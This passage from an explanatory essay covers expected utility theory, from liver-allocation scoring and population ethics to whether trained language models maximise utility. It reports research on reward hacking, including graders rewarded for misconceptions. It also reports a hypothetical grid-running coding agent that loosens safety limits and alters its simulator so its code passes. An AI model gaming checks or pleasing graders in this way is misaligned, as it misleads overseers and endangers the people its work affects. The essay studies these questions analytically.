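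Their main result explains the dispute. If the only outcomes are "survived" and "died", a preference for the riskier game doesn't fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms if the outcome also records which game the player chose and what would have happened in each. Transitivity can fail if we translate this ranking back into plain survival in a way that depends on which options are available.

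The taxi designer's limit on energy use also fits the axioms once the outcome is described in more detail, as a fleet's whole day. In the transplant case, though, nobody can ever observe part of the added detail. Koch and colleagues note that the expected value can generally be calculated from ordinary data only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. The Transplant Benefit Score has this form, but a rule against doing harm generally doesn't.

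### Claims that may not be comparable

Counterfactual utility still assumes completeness, the axiom that any two options can be ranked. Some philosophers think that values don't always allow such a ranking, even with more information or better measurement.

Suppose Carla has itching so severe that she can't sleep or work, but she would probably live for years without a transplant. David feels fairly well but has a 40% chance of dying within the year. A doctor who knows both cases thoroughly might judge that neither has the stronger claim. Now suppose new tests show that a transplant would give David one more day of life than the doctor had thought. If the two claims had been exactly equal, the extra day should make David's stronger. Few people would say that it does, so the claims can't have been equal.

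Ruth Chang defends this kind of argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Others call them incomparable. On either view, assigning each option a single number can't represent the judgement, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. John Broome has argued instead that many hard comparisons are vague, just as it can be vague whether someone is bald. A vague comparison doesn't give us an exact number either.

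Incomplete preferences can still rule out some choices. One approach uses several utility functions and ranks one patient above another only if every function does. Horizons of five and 20 years rank Aisha and Brian in opposite orders, so this approach leaves them unranked. It would still rank Brian above a patient who gained less at both horizons.

The UK scheme already avoids comparing some claims directly. Patients such as Carla go on a separate list for "variant syndromes". When a liver reaches this stage, a random draw gives it a 10% chance of going to that list. Priority then goes to the patient of suitable size and blood group who has waited longest. In the first seven and a half years, the draw sent 491 of 4,910 livers there. The 10% matches these patients' share of new registrations, so nobody had to say how many nights of itching equal a given risk of death. But the percentage still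 determines how many livers go to each group, and a different one would have helped different people.

### Eckersley's argument against a single utility function

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued more generally in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, including medical decisions, shouldn't have a single exact objective function. His evidence came from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

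Derek Parfit's *mere addition paradox* shows the problem. Suppose world A has 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 each. World A+ has the same people at 10, plus another 1,000 at 4, whose lives are worth living. World B has 2,000 people at 8. Many people find three claims plausible:

- A+ is at least as good as A, because it adds worthwhile lives and harms nobody.
- B is better than A+, because welfare is higher in total and more equal.
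- A is better than B, because everyone in it is better off.

No ranking can satisfy all three claims, since the first two make B better than A. Someone might give up the third claim here, but repeating the steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and the same reasoning makes that population better than A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius and others later proved that larger sets of plausible conditions also conflict.

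Eckersley proposed that a system should be uncertain about its objective, either by leaving some options unranked or by giving probabilities to several complete rankings. He proved that the impossibility theorems put a lower limit on this uncertainty. Every complete ranking violates at least one of Parfit's three claims, so the probabilities of violating each claim must add up to at least 1. The system must therefore give at least one of the claims a probability of a third or more of being wrong.

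The argument has less force for livers than for climate policy, because the patients on the waiting list already exist and the theorems are mostly about who should come into existence. A sum of years lived by a fixed group doesn't lead to Parfit's paradox. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can also have a consistent utility function, so the theorems don't rule one out. They do show that any exact function conflicts with at least one belief that many people hold firmly, which is a good reason for a designer not to be certain of hers.

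A system that is uncertain about its utility function also needs a rule for choosing. If it averages the possible functions and picks the option with the highest average, it is again using a single number, and someone must put the functions on a common scale. If it leaves the options unranked, something else must determine the choice.

### Someone must get the liver

A transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond to an offer, so it must decide before philosophers agree, and a liver that nobody accepts is wasted. Defenders of an explicit score can therefore argue that when doctors choose without a formula, their choices still imply weights for age, suffering and risk of death, but patients can't see those weights and different hospitals may apply different ones.

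This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't prove that every pair of claims has a correct ranking. Having to choose between Carla and David doesn't make one claim stronger, just as having to pick one of two good careers doesn't make it the better one. NHS Blood and Transplant could use a score when every plausible horizon gives the same order, and a lottery or time on the list when different horizons give different orders. The lottery's odds would also be a weight, but the weight would be visible and wouldn't be presented as a measure of whose life is worth more.

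Publishing the weights would let patients see which judgement to dispute, but it wouldn't justify the weights, as Laufer and colleagues' warning about treating optimisation as a justification implies. The patient organisations found the present score's weights unclear, and PSC Support backs the draft review's proposal for a tool that would let doctors and patients calculate scores themselves. The charity considers this essential for appeals, because patients can't challenge their place on the list without knowing what determined it.

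## Whether the trained system itself maximises expected utility

The software behind the liver score subtracts one prediction from another and prints the result, so nobody would say that it wants patients to live longer. Large language models are harder to classify. If we ask a model whether it would rather receive a kayak or see global poverty fall by 10%, it usually picks an option, and its answers over thousands of such questions can be consistent enough to fit a utility function. On the behavioural reading, such a model chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. We can't tell from its training objective whether this is true.

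### What training selects

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. This produces a policy that scored well in past situations, but many other policies could have earned the same score. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever it drops litter into a bin, and the bin is always red. The robot may have learned to put litter in bins, to put litter in red things, or to do whatever raises the reward. All three policies behave identically during training and differ only when the robot meets a blue bin or can reach the button that delivers the reward.

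*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we shouldn't expect robots to end up with the third policy. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. If the robot's network was detecting litter and steering towards the bin, training strengthens the detecting and the steering, but doesn't automatically add a desire for reward. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as litter in the bin. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

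Turner also claims that reward isn't a kind of utility, because its function is to change the network, not to express how good an outcome is. The driving rewards give his claim some support, since researchers adjusted many of them simply to get the car to learn. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between the states an agent steers towards and the measure of success that shaped it. If training stops before release, the released agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from rewards.

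The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied below the essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will score higher by choosing actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Suppose graders mark a model's research summaries, and on 95% of topics the most accurate summary gets a mark of 1. On the other 5%, a popular misconception gets 1 and the truth gets 0. A model that aims for accuracy averages 0.95, while one that aims for high marks averages 1. Training that keeps improving the score should therefore favour the second model.

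Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, answered that a system might settle on the task early, while task and reward still agree, and then never explore the cases where they differ. Other pressures in training could also outweigh a small difference in score. Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration would have this effect unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is rare.

Varied training may strengthen Christiano's case. *Physics of RL* formalises the idea that training on many environments favours habits that are useful in all of them, if what the system learns in one carries over to the others. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could help with a thousand tasks, while a habit of finding bins helps with one. But a habit of following instructions could also help with a thousand, and it does worse only where graders reward something else. Turner similarly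 argues that broad training may reinforce thinking about reward, but selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often reward and instructions conflict, and on whether training includes those cases.

Turner acknowledged that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual way to build a chatbot. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen processing that already concerns them. A coding model that passes its tests by copying the expected answers into the program doesn't settle whether it seeks reward. It may have learned only to pass tests, and its behaviour would differ from reward-seeking only if it could get the reward while failing the tests.

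### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Researchers can also study the finished model directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told the models to reply only "A" or "B". For most of the experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

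With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a selection, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons. They then fitted a *random utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of ½. The model then chooses the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. This closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models, but here it describes the language model's own answers.

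The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, but in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

One test of the expected utility property used lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. It compared each lottery's utility, estimated from the model's choices, with the average utility of its prizes. The mean error was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The same was true for events whose probabilities the models had to judge for themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average over the possible Democratic winners. For these events, the correlation between MMLU score and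 error was −0.68.

A model with a small average error can still make the choices that Allais described. Suppose a model values £2,400 at 0.98, on a scale where £0 is worth 0 and £2,500 is worth 1. In the first pair, the certain £2,400 is worth 0.98 and the gamble on £2,500 is worth 0.977. In the second, the 34% chance of £2,400 is worth 0.333 and the 33% chance of £2,500 is worth 0.330. If the model overvalued only the last gamble, by 0.01, it would choose the certain £2,400 in the first pair but the chance of £2,500 in the second, which violates independence.

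Coherent answers also don't show whose preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as various American politicians. The resulting utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One network can therefore produce different utility functions depending on the character in the prompt. When the prompt names no character, the answers may describe the model's usual assistant role, but we need other evidence to tell whether that role has preferences that guide behaviour.

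### Changing the wording, the order and the task

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when they translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options or placed unrelated software records before the question. The order of the outcomes was a bigger problem, because a model with no clear favourite sometimes gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which greatly improved the fit. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking one letter is how the models express indifference.

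Later studies also found sensitivity to order and framing. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested choices between short-term and long-term rewards in 30 models. Changing the framing shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used four wordings and both orders for every pair of items, and found that several hidden rankings predicted the choices better than one. A mixture of rankings needn't behave like a single ranking, as in the example of the three groups of human raters whose majority preferences formed a cycle.

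Changing the task has a larger effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. It asked the same questions either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and let the models reason before answering. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" and which was more democratic. For each model and trait, the paper compared the answers between every pair of tasks, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most, with differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest, with 15.

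In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes. The categories stayed in broadly the same order across tasks, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported such rates as facts about a model, for example that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

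Part of this instability is arithmetic, because a modest change in utility can produce a large change in an exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N units of a good as a · ln N + b. If two goods both have a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b makes one unit of the first worth ten of the second, and widening that gap by 0.9 multiplies the rate by about 2.5. But a rate that depends on whether the model is writing a news article or a Reddit post is still a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere.

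The two studies are compatible, because a model can be consistent within each task and still differ between tasks. A single utility function could cover all the tasks if the outcome included the kind of text the model was writing. That would make sense for a scriptwriter, who may choose the option that suits the script, but we could then infer less about one setting from a test in another.

### Whether the preferred outcome changes the work

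If a model's fitted utilities guide its behaviour, it should work harder for outcomes that it ranks highly. Suppose extra care would raise an essay's chance of winning a competition from 50% to 60%. The higher chance of winning adds 0.2 to expected utility if the prize has a utility of 2 compared with losing, and 0.05 if the prize has a utility of 0.5. If the effort of taking extra care lowered utility by 0.1, an expected utility maximiser would make that effort only for the prize with a utility of 2.

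Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test of this kind on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as policies and numbers of lives saved, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. They compared work on the same task when the promised outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and when it came from the bottom third. A panel of language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome. Other comparisons changed different parts of the prompt.

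| First prompt, compared with the second | How often judges preferred the first (ties excluded) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort, compared with none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

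A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they could evidently have done better. Promising an outcome they preferred did not improve it, even compared with promising no outcome. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, but promising a harmful outcome did make their work worse. That effect is only weak evidence that they weighed outcomes, because Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

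Other tests found more of a connection. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also report that a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences were reflected in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or null results for task performance. So the fitted utilities are better at predicting what a model will choose or recommend than how well it will perform a task.

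### Exploiting an agent in three trades

Another argument is that capable systems will become expected utility maximisers whatever their training objective, because agents that don't maximise expected utility can be exploited. The person with cyclic preferences between tea, coffee and milk, for example, paid for three swaps and ended with the drink she started with. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. On this argument, a capable system would presumably notice and avoid such losses, and so come to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

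A trader could exploit preferences that depend on the task in a similar way. Suppose a model would give up to five bicycles for a kayak while writing a Reddit post, but would sell a kayak for anything over two bicycles while writing a news article. The trader could sell it a kayak for four bicycles during the first task and buy the kayak back for three during the second, gaining one bicycle from each pair of trades.

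### The charge that the conclusion is empty

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can give a utility of 1 to the exact history that a system produces and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches then maximises expected utility, and so does the tea drinker who paid three pennies to end up where she began. If every possible system maximises expected utility in this sense, we can't infer from it that advanced systems will pursue goals, gather resources or resist shutdown.

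The objection works when outcomes can be whole histories. If we fix a list of outcomes in advance, the claim rules out most patterns of choice. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns of choice, but only 3.6 million of these, about one in ten million, are consistent with a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues' results are informative because their models could easily have failed this test. But Shah's point still applies to the wider argument, because a ranking of 500 sentences doesn't imply that a system has long-term plans.

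Katja Grace's reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that a system has a reason to become more consistent over time if it already pursues some goals inconsistently and can see that this leaves it worse off by its own standards. This reply doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no standards by which it is worse off.

### Keeping incomplete preferences without losing money

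In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) objects to an earlier step in the argument. Many writers on AI safety cite theorems as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards, but Thornley found that none of these theorems states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's give the conditions under which an expected utility can represent preferences, but neither concerns exploitation. The *complete class theorem* does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

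Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails. Suppose an agent has no ranking between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change this. It starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second trade. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences either, because it doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album.

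Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. He shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. He adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they can't force an agent with incomplete preferences to satisfy those axioms.

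A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* said Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of making the argument. One possible reply is that an agent following his rule may act as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses the plain egg, just as someone who ranked the album higher would. But if the same agent starts with the album and a dollar, it may swap them for the egg and then refuse the plain album. No utility function over possessions fits both sequences, although the agent never ends up with something worse than it gave up. A utility function could fit both if outcomes included the history of trades, but Shah's objection would then apply.

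Thornley's distinction between indifference and having no ranking also matters when researchers measure preferences in language models. Suppose a model choosing between a kayak and a bicycle always answers "A", whichever item is listed as "A". If it is indifferent, adding $10 to the kayak should make it choose the kayak in both orders. If it still answers "A", it may have no ranking between them. Averaging the original answers over the two orders gives 50% whether the model is indifferent or has no ranking, so the fitted utility treats a missing preference as an exact tie.

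In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument and concluded that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails can help us to model advanced AI. One weakness is that a system that is exploitable in theory loses nothing unless somebody offers it the right trades. A chatbot that only summarises documents may never receive such offers, and removing every inconsistency could cost its developers more than it saves. A system that buys and sells all day faces much more pressure to be consistent, because other traders profit from its mistakes.

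### What the different views predict

If the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found continues, later models' choices between lotteries should come still closer to maximising expected utility. If those utilities also become the models' goals, exchange rates should vary less from task to task, and models should begin to do better work when it leads to outcomes they prefer. The studies from 2026 don't show this yet, and Trhlik and colleagues found that more capable models seemed to be more sensitive to the task.

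On Turner's account, trained systems will mostly pursue things that regularly accompanied reward, and may leave a reward button alone because pressing it would change what they pursue. Christiano's reply implies that stronger training will produce more systems that please the grader at the expense of the task. We could test this by giving systems unfamiliar tasks in which they must choose between pleasing the grader and doing the task. Very capable systems could keep gaps in their preferences if Thornley is right, whereas the exploitation argument implies that these gaps will close.

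Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what would happen if a very capable system did maximise a fixed but imperfect objective that scores only outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is scored on having few power cuts and on passing scores in a simulator. Since most power cuts are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

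They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective must contain at least

(1/a) · D

bits of information about what its designer wants. Here a measures how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the lowest value the designer considers safe, and the second with a probability close to the value that results from maximising an arbitrary objective.

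If these two values are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. But Marklund and colleagues think that specifying a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes. If it takes one terabyte, D is about 4 trillion bits and the minimum rises to half a million terabytes. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

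The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But a designer who wants to avoid a blackout in one town almost certainly wants to avoid one in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that such grouping wouldn't help the coding agent much, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

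The theorem also assumes the behavioural reading, because its agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. If Turner is right that trained systems don't pursue their reward, the theorem doesn't apply directly to a training objective. It could still apply to another fixed goal the system had learned, if the system maximised that goal and the other conditions held.

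Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent can make an imperfect objective useful. They add a penalty, of the same form as the KL penalty in language model tuning, for moving away from a harmless starting policy. With a strong enough penalty, maximising some objectives that contain very little information about the designer's preferences still improves on the starting policy. Under the conditions of the first theorem, maximising the same objectives without the penalty would lead to catastrophe.
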